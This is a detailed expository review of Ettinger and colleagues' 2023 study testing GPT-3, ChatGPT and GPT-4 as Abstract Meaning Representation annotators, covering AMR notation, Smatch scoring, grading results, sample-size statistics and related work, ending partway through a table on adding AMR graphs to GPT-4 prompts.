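# Ettinger and colleagues on language models as annotators of Abstract Meaning Representation

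## What Abstract Meaning Representation records and why the authors tested language models on it

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph of concepts connected by labelled relations. Trained annotators have produced these graphs by hand for tens of thousands of English sentences. In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) used AMR to test large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They took the models' fluency as given and asked whether the models could also analyse a sentence and identify what happens in it, who takes part, and which words add detail to which.

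Allyson Ettinger, Jena Hwang, Valentina Pyatkin, Chandra Bhagavatula and Yejin Choi worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle; Choi also had a post at the University of Washington. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, "out of the box", without extra training for the task. The paper's title is the instruction they gave to ChatGPT and GPT-4. They called the result a status report and a "reality check", meant to balance frequent claims about how widely these models succeed and how intelligent they are. The models produced almost no graphs that an expert would accept as a whole.

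Annotation is slow, and few people can do it, so a model that could do it reliably would be useful however much or little one thinks it understands. Ettinger and colleagues also thought the results might have implications for how robustly the models represent meaning, a much larger claim that they worded carefully at the outset.

### From a sentence to a graph

*Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, by Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), introduced AMR in its present form. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences paired with trees that show their grammar, inspired the work. Researchers had used it to train programs that analyse syntax, and the programs improved every year. There was no similar resource for meaning. Separate projects annotated things such as names, pronouns and expressions of time, each with its own test. Banarescu and colleagues wanted a single graph per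 sentence that covered all of this and remained readable to people.

Take their example, "The boy wants to go". The graph has three nodes, one for each concept: wanting, a boy, and going. Annotators write it in brackets:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-01
      :ARG0 b))
```

The letter before each slash is a variable that names one particular thing or event, so `b / boy` means that b is a boy. The labels that begin with a colon are relations, which run from the concept outside the bracket to whatever follows the label. The top node, here `want-01`, is the root of the graph and stands for the focus of the sentence. The last line has only the variable `b`, which refers back to the boy, so the boy is both the one who wants and the one who would go. The English sentence leaves readers to infer who would go, but an annotator has to record it in the graph.

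The verb senses and numbered roles come from PropBank, an inventory of English verb senses that gives each sense its own numbered list of participants, called arguments. The suffix in `want-01` identifies one sense of "want". For `describe-01`, ARG0 is the describer, ARG1 is the thing described, and ARG2 is what the describer describes it as. ARG0 is often the one who acts, but for `receive-01` it is the receiver. Someone can therefore fully understand a sentence and still put the wrong number on a role just because they don't know the PropBank entry.

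AMR adds information not covered by the verb's list as a modifier, with a relation such as `:time`, `:location`, `:manner` or `:purpose`. It has about a hundred relations in all. In "The soldier hummed to the girl as she walked to town", the soldier is ARG0 of the humming, and the whole walking event modifies the humming as its time. The girl is a single node that fills two roles, as the boy did.

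Much of the difficulty lies in the word "abstract". Sentences with the same basic meaning should get the same graph, however they are worded. "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine" both come out as:

```
(a / adjust-01
   :ARG0 (g / girl)
   :ARG1 (m / machine))
```

An annotator who followed the grammar of the second sentence would build the graph around its verb, "made", but the right analysis leaves that verb out. Annotators need the same judgement for nouns. They represent "investor" as a person who invests, but as Banarescu and colleagues point out, they can't represent "treasurer" as a person who treasures.

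Small differences in structure can also change the meaning. The graphs for "The boy need not go" and "The boy must not go" contain the same three concepts, obligation, going and boy, and one negation. The negation applies to the obligation in "need not" and to the going in "must not".

The top node is not always an event. Ettinger and colleagues use, for example, the sentence "It didn't warrant such a reaction, but he was thoughtless". The root of its expert graph is `contrast-01`, which comes from the word "but", and the main event, `warrant-01`, is one level down. A model can find the event and still miss how the two halves of the sentence relate.

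AMR leaves out a good deal, some of it on purpose. It does not record articles, plurals or tense, and it does not distinguish real events from wished-for ones, so the wanting and the going in the boy's sentence have equal status. Sentences that mean the same thing can also get different graphs, as Mansouri (2025) shows in *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* with "He was absent" and "He was not present". An AMR graph is thus a partial record of meaning, made under conventions that already filled a fifty-page guideline in 2013. A test that uses AMR measures both how well the sentence is understood and how well the conventions are known, and separating the two takes some care.

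### Scoring a parse, and what the score misses

A parse is the graph that a person or a program gives for a sentence, and the gold parse is the expert-made graph that serves as the standard. To compare the two, researchers mostly use Smatch, which Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, introduced in the same year as the new AMR. The method breaks each graph into triples, which are its smallest separate facts. "The boy wants to go" has six:

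| Triple | In words |
|---|---|
| instance(w, want-01) | w is an event of wanting |
| instance(b, boy) | b is a boy |
| instance(g, go-01) | g is an event of going |
| ARG0(w, b) | the boy does the wanting |
| ARG1(w, g) | the going is what he wants |
| ARG0(g, b) | the boy does the going |

The score measures how far the two sets of triples overlap. In the form that Li and Fowlie (2025), in *GPT makes a poor AMR parser*, give it,

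Smatch = 2 × shared triples / (triples in the gold parse + triples in the other parse)

The Smatch score runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the parse's triples that are right) and recall (the share of the gold triples that the parse contains). Variable names are arbitrary (one annotator's b may be another's x), so the program searches for the pairing of variables that gives the highest score.

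If a parser leaves off the last line of the boy's graph, its parse has five triples, all correct, while the gold parse has six. The score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 5) = 10/11, or 0.91. That score suggests an excellent parse, but the graph no longer records who is to go, so the boy might want his sister to go.

A parse that keeps the whole structure but replaces `go-01` with another verb of departure, such as "leave", matches on five of its six triples and scores 10/12, or 0.83. That is lower than the score for the parse that lost a participant, even though the meaning has hardly changed. Cai and Knight's own worked example compares the boy's sentence with "the boy wants the football". The two sentences have six and five triples, four of which match, so the score is still 8/11, or 0.73, despite the plainly different meaning.

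Smatch gives every triple the same weight, and the longer the sentence, the less one missing triple lowers the score. If the gold parse has forty triples, a parser that omits only one scores 0.99, whichever one it is. Ettinger and colleagues considered Smatch well suited to large-scale comparison but inadequate for showing in detail what a model can and cannot do. They reported Smatch scores for GPT-4 but based their main findings on grading by hand.

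### How far the experts agree

The standard for an "expert linguistic annotator" depends on how well human experts do, and they do not agree perfectly. Banarescu and colleagues had four expert annotators write graphs for 100 sentences of newswire and 80 sentences of web text. The four then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus graph for each sentence. The average annotator scored 0.83 against the consensus on newswire and 0.79 on web text. Pairs of newly trained annotators had an agreement score of 0.71 with each other on 382 web sentences.

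Those expert figures date from before the team adjusted its editing software to make annotators more consistent. Practice also seems to help. Cai and Knight followed four annotators through five rounds of four *Wall Street Journal* sentences each. The annotators' scores against the consensus rose from between 0.74 and 0.85 in the first round to between 0.79 and 0.92 in the last, although one annotator barely improved. These scores are somewhat generous because each annotator helped form the consensus. Pairs of annotators scored between 0.73 and 0.88 against each other in the last round.

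So an expert does not reproduce the gold parse exactly, and it would be unfair to require a model to. Some of the disagreement must be error, but some comes from sentences that allow more than one reasonable graph. This is a second reason to use expert judgement in the grading, besides the fact that Smatch does not account for which facts matter.

Banarescu and colleagues' annotators took seven to ten minutes to write a sentence's graph from scratch and one to three minutes to correct an existing one. Ettinger and colleagues took part of their gold standard from AMR 3.0, a published collection of about 59,000 handmade graphs, and from a published, hand-annotated translation of *The Little Prince*. They also wanted sentences from 2023 that could not have appeared with their graphs in any model's training data. They ran an automatic parser on these sentences, and one of them, an expert in AMR,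 corrected the output. This was a sensible way to save time, though a corrected graph may keep some of the parser's choices where an annotator starting from scratch would have chosen differently.

### What earlier work had shown

By 2023, some evidence already suggested that language models could do something of this kind. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 turn questions into database queries. They used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains some worked examples and the model stays unchanged. (Zero-shot prompting gives only the instruction.) For each question, they chose up to 20 similar examples from a pool of 200. Between 63% and 86% of the queries returned the right answer, depending on the subject area.

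GPT-3 had a lot of help with this. It only had to rewrite each question in a stiff, controlled English, such as "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice", which a program could convert mechanically into a query. A filter also blocked any word that could not continue a valid output. On a smaller sample, GPT-3 got between 62% and 89% right with both aids, and between 39% and 66% when it wrote raw queries with no filter. Evidently the output format can hide part of what a model can do, which is also a problem for any test of AMR.

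Shin and Van Durme (2021), in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*, repeated the work with Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data included program code. Codex averaged 78.5% in controlled English, compared with 76.5% for GPT-3, and its accuracy fell much less when it had to write queries directly. On a harder collection of requests to a digital assistant, where the output had to match the structure of the reference program, it reached only 34%. These were all narrow domains. A question about meetings and attendees has a limited range of possible meanings, whereas AMR has to cover whatever appears in a newspaper, a web forum or a novel.

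Supervised parsers for AMR itself were much stronger. For their 2023 sentences, Ettinger and colleagues used the SPRING parser, which Bevilacqua, Blloshmi and Navigli (2021) described in *One SPRING to Rule Them Both*. Bevilacqua and colleagues started from BART, a language model trained to restore deliberately damaged English text, and trained it further on sentences paired with gold parses, with each graph written as a string of symbols.

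Bai, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Graph Pre-training for AMR Parsing and Generation*, added a stage in which BART also learned to restore damaged AMR graphs. Their parser, AMRBART, trained on 55,635 pairs from AMR 3.0 and scored 84.2 on that collection's test sentences, against 83.0 for SPRING. This is nominally as good as the human experts of 2013, but they were scored on different sentences, and a graph with a high Smatch score can still contain a serious mistake. A version trained on the earlier AMR 2.0 collection scored 85.4 on that collection's own test set but only 63.2 on biomedical text.

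Neither line of work answered Ettinger and colleagues' question. The query experiments used representations far simpler than AMR. The BART parsers did handle AMR, but only after training on tens of thousands of worked examples, which makes it hard to tell how much of their skill came from those examples and how much from BART's original training on English. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 presumably had some AMR in their training data, since guidelines and sample graphs are easy to find online, but Ettinger and colleagues didn't train them further and prompted them for parses with either no examples or five.

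## Expert grading of whole parses

Ettinger and colleagues tested the models on only 30 sentences, because an expert had to check every graph by hand. Ten sentences came from AMR 3.0, ten from *The Little Prince*, and ten from news sites and blogs dated January 2023 or later. For the first two sources, they kept sentences of 40 to 300 characters, which left 413 candidates from AMR 3.0 and 67 from *The Little Prince*. They drew ten from each at random, making sure that the lengths varied, and picked the news and blog sentences by hand.

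The zero-shot prompt consisted of the sentence and one instruction: "Provide an AMR (Abstract Meaning Representation) parse for this sentence." ChatGPT and GPT-4 also received the words of the paper's title as a system message, a standing instruction given before the user's request. For the few-shot test, Ettinger and colleagues added five sentences with their gold parses, chosen for their similarity to the test sentence. The examples for *The Little Prince* came from elsewhere in the same book. Those for the AMR 3.0 and 2023 sentences came from the AMR 3.0 training set, so only the 2023 sentences had examples from a different source.

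Ettinger and colleagues did not try to find the best wording for their prompts. They argued that a failure on a clear enough prompt counts against the model, and that a model that succeeds only with particular phrasing is brittle. This is a sensible way to test whether models are ready to work as annotators, but a less convincing way to find out what they have learned, especially since five examples made a large difference.

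### What counted as correct

The expert graded each parse as a whole on four criteria:

| Criterion | What the parse needs |
|---|---|
| Basic form | Concepts, labelled relations and nested brackets |
| Top node | The right concept at the root |
| Main event | The right event highest in the graph, ignoring links such as "and" or contrast |
| Overall acceptability | A valid AMR representation of the sentence, whether or not it matches the gold parse |

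The basic form criterion was easy to meet. One ChatGPT output failed it because it put almost every word of the sentence in its own square brackets, with no relations. Another passed even though its concepts had malformed labels such as `default-01~e.0`.

The grading was lenient about content too. A concept counted as correct even if its verb sense or grammatical ending differed from the gold parse, or if it was a synonym. For "She served as a president", the gold parse uses `have-organization-role-91`, AMR's standard way to represent someone's job, but the authors accepted any version of "serve". For relations, they checked only whether a model had distinguished arguments from modifiers, so using ARG0 in place of ARG1 was not marked as an error. These rules remove much of the penalty for not knowing PropBank's entries.

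To grade overall acceptability, one of the authors, an expert in AMR, judged whether each graph could be a valid representation under the annotation guidelines. The expert forgave small errors of structure or format if the correct meaning was still recoverable. A strict comparison would have given every model a score of zero, because no parse matched its gold parse perfectly.

### Results with no examples and with five

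The scores are proportions of the 30 sentences, which the authors published to one decimal place:

| Model | Examples | Basic form | Main event | Top node | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

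Without examples, GPT-4 produced outputs that all looked like AMR, but none was acceptable. For "It didn't warrant such a reaction, but he was thoughtless", it got the top node wrong and turned the auxiliary "did", which AMR omits, into a concept, `did-01`. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's zero-shot ability consisted mostly of mimicking the surface format. That seems slightly harsh, since a model needs more than the format to find the main event in 40% of sentences.

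Given five examples, GPT-4 correctly put `contrast-01` at the root of its parse of the same sentence and `warrant-01` below it, though the expert still rejected the parse. Across the 30 sentences, GPT-4's main-event score rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The examples were parses of other sentences, so a model could learn from them how AMR handles a word like "but", though hardly what the new sentence meant. The zero-shot failure was therefore probably due in part to unfamiliarity with AMR's conventions.

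Acceptability barely changed. The criterion is demanding because one serious mistake anywhere makes the whole graph unacceptable, so a model can score low even when much of its analysis is correct. For example, if a graph has twenty facts and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, only about 12% of its graphs will have no mistakes.

Ettinger and colleagues did not grade a human annotator or a supervised parser in the same way, so their table has no benchmark for acceptability. The nearest one is in Opitz and Frank's *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (2022), where an experienced annotator answered a similar yes-or-no question about 800 graphs from two supervised parsers, built on the language models BART and T5. On *The Little Prince*, the annotator accepted 58% of the BART parser's graphs and 69% of the T5 parser's. On AMR 3.0, the annotator accepted 62% from each.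 Opitz and Frank had picked sentences on which the two parsers disagreed, which probably made the sample harder than average. Even good parsers, then, often produce graphs that an expert rejects, though the annotator accepted a far higher share of their graphs than Ettinger and colleagues accepted of GPT-4's.

### One sentence in detail

"Thus you can imagine my amazement, at sunrise," says the narrator of *The Little Prince*, "when I was awakened by an odd little voice." The gold parse nests `amaze-01` under `imagine-01`, which in turn sits under `possible-01` and `cause-01`. GPT-4, with five examples, produced a much flatter graph with the amazement at the top:

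| Part of the sentence | Gold parse | GPT-4's parse |
|---|---|---|
| "Thus" | `cause-01`, the top node | A `:manner` modifier of the waking |
| "can" | `possible-01` | Missing |
| "you … imagine" | `imagine-01`, with "you" as ARG0 | Missing, apart from the label `:mode imaginal` on the amazement |
| "my amazement" | `amaze-01`, with the narrator as ARG1 | `amaze-01`, the top node, with the narrator as ARG0 |
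| "I was awakened by … voice" | `wake-01`, with the voice as ARG0 and the narrator as ARG1 | `awake-01`, with the narrator as ARG0 and the voice as ARG1 |
| "odd little" | Two modifiers of the voice | The same |
| "at sunrise" | The time of the amazement and of the waking | The time of the waking |

The graph omits both the person addressed and the act of imagining. In AMR the `:mode` relation marks things like commands and yes-no questions, so "imaginal" looks like a made-up value standing in for the missing verb. Ettinger and colleagues were willing to overlook the nodes for "thus" and "can", but the graph still fails to capture the point of the sentence, an invitation to imagine the narrator's amazement.

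They did credit GPT-4 with capturing the waking and its two participants, but their rules ignore argument numbers. If `awake-01` numbers its roles as `wake-01` does, GPT-4's graph has the narrator waking the voice. Ignoring a wrong number is fair when a model hasn't learned a PropBank entry, but it can also hide a mistake about who did what to whom.

Opitz and Frank discuss a supervised parser's graph of the same sentence. The parser placed the imagining and the amazement correctly but left out the waking, so in its graph the voice itself amazes the narrator. The graph had a Smatch score of 0.88, but the annotator still judged it unacceptable. By a hand count, GPT-4's graph has 17 triples and the gold parse has 22, with nine in common, which gives a Smatch score of 18/39, or 0.46. An acceptability score doesn't distinguish between these two failures, although the supervised parser's graph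 is much closer to the gold parse.

### Comparison with a supervised parser

Ettinger and colleagues also computed Smatch scores for GPT-4's five-example parses and for AMRBART, the supervised parser that Bai and colleagues had trained on AMR 3.0. The Smatch program could not read many of GPT-4's graphs because of serious formatting errors, so Ettinger and colleagues scored GPT-4 in three ways.

For the first set of scores, Ettinger and colleagues made no repairs and replaced every unreadable graph with a single-node placeholder, which scores close to zero. For the second, a program kept only the first complete graph in each output, deleted unmatched closing brackets, and renamed any variable that stood for two different things. Graphs that were still unreadable became placeholders. For the third, they fixed the remaining format errors by hand.

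| Parser | AMR 3.0 | 2023 sentences | *The Little Prince* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRBART | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, no repairs | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, automatic repairs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4, automatic and manual repairs | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Mansouri takes GPT-4's perfect mark for basic form to mean that 100% of the AMRs were valid, but a graph could pass that test and still be unreadable to a program. On the 2023 sentences, repairs raised the score from 0.26 to 0.47, so formatting accounted for much of the apparent weakness there. The different source of the examples may also have contributed. Once the formatting was fixed, GPT-4 scored almost as well on the new sentences as on the others.

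Even then it was far behind AMRBART, though the comparison favours AMRBART in two small ways. The AMR 3.0 test sentences came from the development set, which Bai and colleagues had used to choose their best model. For the 2023 sentences, the gold parses were corrected output from SPRING, and AMRBART's pre-training had included 200,000 SPRING parses.

The second point is a known problem in work on syntax. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) asked trained annotators to review either a person's analysis or a parser's output for the same 360 sentences. One parser's accuracy was 82.3% when measured against the reviewed human analyses, and 89.2% against the reviewed version of its own output. Against the reviewed output of a rival parser, it still scored about two points higher than against the reviewed human analyses. Correcting a parser's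 AMR graphs may well have the same effect.

Neither advantage applies to *The Little Prince*, where the gap was smallest but still 0.24, too large to be explained by how the authors made the gold parses. In at least some later work, prompted models still trail trained parsers. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) reports substantially lower scores for two open models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, without training for the task. By contrast, LLaMA-3.2 reached 0.804 on AMR 3.0 after fine-tuning, according to *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025).

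### How much thirty sentences can show

Ettinger and colleagues defended their small sample as a compromise. Detailed expert grading takes time, and some prominent work on GPT-4 had discussed the model's abilities based on single outputs. They argued that thirty sentences from three sources were enough to give some insight into the trends, but said the sample did not support statistical comparisons or claims about how the patterns would hold at a larger scale.

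The zeros need particular care. The usual error bar for a success rate p on n sentences is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, as if thirty failures proved that success was impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula for small tests of language models. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula only for large samples.)

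An exact bound is easy to work out. If the true success rate is π, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to a small probability α and solve for the highest rate that remains plausible:

π = 1 − α^(1/n)

With n = 30 and α = 0.05, the result is 0.095, so a model that writes an acceptable parse for nearly one sentence in ten would still have a 5% chance of failing on all thirty.

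With five examples, GPT-4 scored 0.1, which after rounding could mean two, three or four acceptable parses out of 30. If it was three, the Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 3% to 26%. The paper's abstract puts success at "virtually 0%" even with examples, which fits GPT-3 and ChatGPT but understates GPT-4's result. Even 26% would be well below the 58% to 69% that Opitz and Frank found for supervised parsers, so the main finding holds. The sample is too small to support finer comparisons, such as ChatGPT's 0.8 against GPT-4's 0.7 for the main event, a difference of only a few sentences.

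Another weakness is that a single expert, who was also an author, judged acceptability, and the paper doesn't report how often a second expert would have agreed. Opitz and Frank also relied on one annotator and listed this as a limitation. A second expert might have changed a few borderline verdicts, but many of the parses were not borderline, since even with five examples GPT-4 got the main event wrong in about three in ten sentences.

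To check whether the models were reciting graphs from their training data, the authors compared the zero-shot results by source, with ten sentences in each group. These are the main-event scores:

| Model | AMR 3.0 | *The Little Prince* | 2023 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ettinger and colleagues saw no notable difference between the public and the new sentences, and pointed out that the 2023 results were nearly identical to those for *The Little Prince*. However, all three models did better on AMR 3.0. For GPT-4 the difference was six sentences against three. Memorisation is not the most likely explanation. The graphs for *The Little Prince* are free to download while AMR 3.0 requires a licence, so models would probably have memorised the free ones first. All three models also parsed the same ten AMR 3.0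 sentences, so a few easy ones would be enough to produce the pattern. No model produced an acceptable zero-shot parse from any source, which is the best evidence against recitation because it would be odd if the models had the gold parses to copy.

ChatGPT's scores by source do not quite match its overall results. Its main-event scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, on ten sentences each, average 0.27, but the overall table lists 0.4. Its basic-form scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.8, but the overall table lists 0.7. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are consistent, so this looks like an error in ChatGPT's rows. It leaves some doubt about whether ChatGPT matched the other two models at finding the main event without examples.

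## Arguments, modifiers and plain-language answers: is the output format to blame?

A model may write a bad parse because it misidentifies who did what in the sentence, or because it makes mistakes with the brackets, variables and numbered roles of AMR. The notation could be the obstacle, since language models learn mostly from ordinary prose and AMR graphs must be a tiny part of their training data. If so, a model should do much better when describing the same structure in English. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by asking the three models an annotator's questions in plain language.

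### An annotator's questions in English

The prompt gave the sentence and then a series of instructions, in roughly the order an annotator would work:

1. Identify the primary event and its predicate, the word or phrase that expresses it. If a word like "and" joins several equally important events, identify that word and then each event.
2. For each primary event, identify the arguments and the modifiers of those arguments.
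3. Identify any further modifiers of each event.

The prompts for plain-language answers included no worked examples. The answers lacked the detail needed to rebuild a whole graph, so Ettinger and colleagues could not judge overall acceptability. They instead graded the parts on four criteria that they also applied to the five-example parses.

One test sentence illustrates what the criteria cover. It begins "The K-pop music sphere constantly churns out the newest catchy K-pop songs" and ends "to vie for listeners' attention". The main event is churning out, and its arguments are the music sphere and the songs. "Constantly" and the purpose, vying for attention, modify the event. "Newest" and "catchy" modify one of the arguments, the songs.

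An output passed on event arguments only if it included every argument of the event and treated each one as an argument. The same rule applied to event modifiers and argument modifiers, so an output that left out "catchy" would fail. These three scores apply only where the model had found the right event. The fourth score counts outputs with at least one spurious addition anywhere, so lower is better.

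| Format | Model | Event arguments | Event modifiers | Argument modifiers | Spurious additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR parse, five examples | GPT-3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| AMR parse, five examples | ChatGPT | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| AMR parse, five examples | GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plain language, no examples | GPT-3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Plain language, no examples | ChatGPT | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
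| Plain language, no examples | GPT-4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The models did slightly better on arguments and slightly worse on event modifiers when they answered in plain language instead of AMR, but Ettinger and colleagues considered these differences too small to interpret in such a small sample. They were struck by how similar the results were in the two formats.

The scores are low in both formats, even though the graders accepted synonyms and ignored role numbers. They would be even lower if they included sentences where the model missed the main event. When given five examples, GPT-4 found the main event in about 70% of its parses, so an argument score of 0.5 on those parses means it got both the event and all its arguments right in only about 35% of sentences.

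### The same sentences in both formats

The clearest parallel between the two formats is GPT-4's mistake on "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows". The sentence has one event, the waking, and "and" joins the two things he woke to. In both formats GPT-4 treated the sentence as describing two separate events, so its arguments and modifiers made little sense. The plain-language prompt may have encouraged this, since it mentions events joined by "and", but the AMR prompt contained no such hint.

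GPT-4 did much better with the K-pop sentence. In both formats it identified the event, churning out, and its arguments, the music sphere and the songs. It also recognised "constantly" and the purpose as modifiers of the event. Its parse lacked `have-degree-91`, the AMR concept for degree, which "newest" requires. The plain-language prompt didn't ask for that much detail, so GPT-4 could not make the same mistake there. In its plain-language answer, however, it listed no modifiers for the music sphere, though "K-pop" is one.

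Ettinger and colleagues noticed that the models were most reliable on a verb with its subject and object. GPT-4 usually got these parts right even when it misread the sentence as a whole. In one example, the speaker says "There was no issue as we boarded the train" and then "we sat down and put the luggage next to us". GPT-4 correctly connected "we" and "the train" to the boarding, and "we" and "the luggage" to the putting. But in both formats it chose the boarding as the main event of the first half, when the point was that there was no issue. "Woke to an angry house" has no direct object, which may be why GPT-4 found it hard even though it is short.

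The sentence about the narrator's amazement in *The Little Prince* is a looser parallel. In its plain-English answer, GPT-4 again missed the act of imagining, but this time it named the waking, not the amazement, as the main event. It also called the narrator the subject and "by an odd little voice" the object. That may explain why its parse seemed to have the narrator waking the voice. GPT-4 may have given the grammatical subject the first argument number, as if the sentence were active.

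### From parallel errors to a limit in analysis

Ettinger and colleagues inferred that trouble with the AMR format could not fully explain the bad parses. The errors, they wrote, "may reflect more fundamental limitations" in the models' capacity to analyse semantic structure. They did not think the English instructions were too complicated, because the models followed every part of them correctly on at least some sentences. They acknowledged that the errors in the two formats were not identical, and attributed many of the differences to what each task required.

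This is reasonable up to a point, but the comparison changes the number of examples as well as the format. The models were given five worked examples for the parses and none for the plain-language answers. With no examples in either format, the notation looks much more important. The models found the main event in 40% of their zero-shot parses, but in plain language they did about as well as in the five-example parses, which scored 70% or 80%, so describing the event in English nearly doubled the score. Some of that gain may come from the plain-language instructions, which specified what to look for, while the zero-shot AMR prompt only requested a parse. The experiment didn't test plain-language answers with five examples. If they had improved as much as the parses did, the format would look like a large part of the problem.

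Similar averages also don't show that a model fails on the same sentences in both formats. GPT-4 got some arguments wrong in 50% of the graded parses and 40% of the graded plain-language answers. Even if both figures covered the same sentences, the share it got wrong in both formats could be anywhere from zero to 40%, and would be 20% if the errors were unrelated. A sentence-by-sentence count would show the overlap, but the paper has only the averages and four pairs of outputs, all from GPT-4. The angry house example is good evidence of a shared misreading, but we can't tell how typical it is.

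Switching to English did not remove AMR's conventions either. One test sentence describes a crocheted top as a standout piece that will look wonderful with a matching skirt or denim shorts. The root of the gold parse is `piece`, a noun. When asked for the primary *event*, GPT-4 answered "look wonderful", which Ettinger and colleagues described as an extreme failure. Its list of arguments and modifiers was muddled, but many people who had never seen AMR would probably choose the same event. In the train sentence, GPT-4 attached "next to us" to the luggage, while AMR makes it an argument of "put". Distinguishing arguments from modifiers takes training in linguistics, and the prompt used both terms without defining them.

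### Using a language and answering questions about it

Both formats also require the model to state its analysis. A person can speak a language fluently without being able to say what a verb's arguments are, so a test of explicit analysis may understate a model's implicit knowledge of language.

For simpler kinds of linguistic knowledge, researchers can compare the two directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To test whether it has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, researchers can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Or they can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and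 three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The tasks covered word prediction, grammar and judgments of plausibility, such as whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview.

The probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as the prompted answers. The two also agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure on questions about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggested treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as performance, a distinction linguists have long made for people. They also cite an opposing view from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources would not help it recover from an error as they would help a person.

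Hu and Levy's results apply to AMR only by analogy. Their prompts asked for judgements that can also be read from the models' probabilities, and they distinguished this task from theoretical analysis, such as drawing a sentence's syntax tree. AMR parsing is much closer to drawing the tree, and no simple comparison of two probabilities corresponds to a whole graph. Hu and Levy also gave the models no worked examples, and they left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not make those models' probabilities available.

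*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), a larger study, tested 21 open models on word prediction and on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. On the grammar pairs, the models were fairly accurate by either method, but the methods agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If each method were right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%.

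Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They took this to mean that explicit knowledge in these models is real but separate from the knowledge the models use to produce text.

On the grammar pairs, however, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did better when measured by direct probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when prompted. Explicit questions may therefore not have disadvantaged a model like GPT-4 much, at least on simple grammar. The separation still matters for Ettinger and colleagues' broader inference, because a model could be poor at describing a sentence's structure and still use that structure when it translates or summarises.

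*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which Ettinger, Hwang and Choi wrote with Peter West and others, supports the more pessimistic view. It proposes that models can produce expert-looking output without a matching ability to understand it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people wrote responses, and then chose the correct response from a set of candidates. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse at choosing. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

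The researchers also questioned the models about texts the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that the story mentioned only one design. The question doesn't require knowing what an argument or a modifier is, so unfamiliar terminology can't explain the error. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4's trouble with AMR came partly from a weakness in understanding. But the test still relied on explicit questions, and the researchers assumed without testing that people would answer well about their own stories.

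### Giving the models the graph

Another way to test what models extract from a sentence is to give them its AMR graph and see whether they do better. If a model has trouble working out who did what, a good graph should help.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, tried this with GPT-4 on five tasks, using graphs from an automatic parser:

| Task | Text alone | Change with AMR |
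|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 |
| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 |
| Detecting logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 |
| Extracting events from biomedical text | 39.65 | −3.87 |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 |

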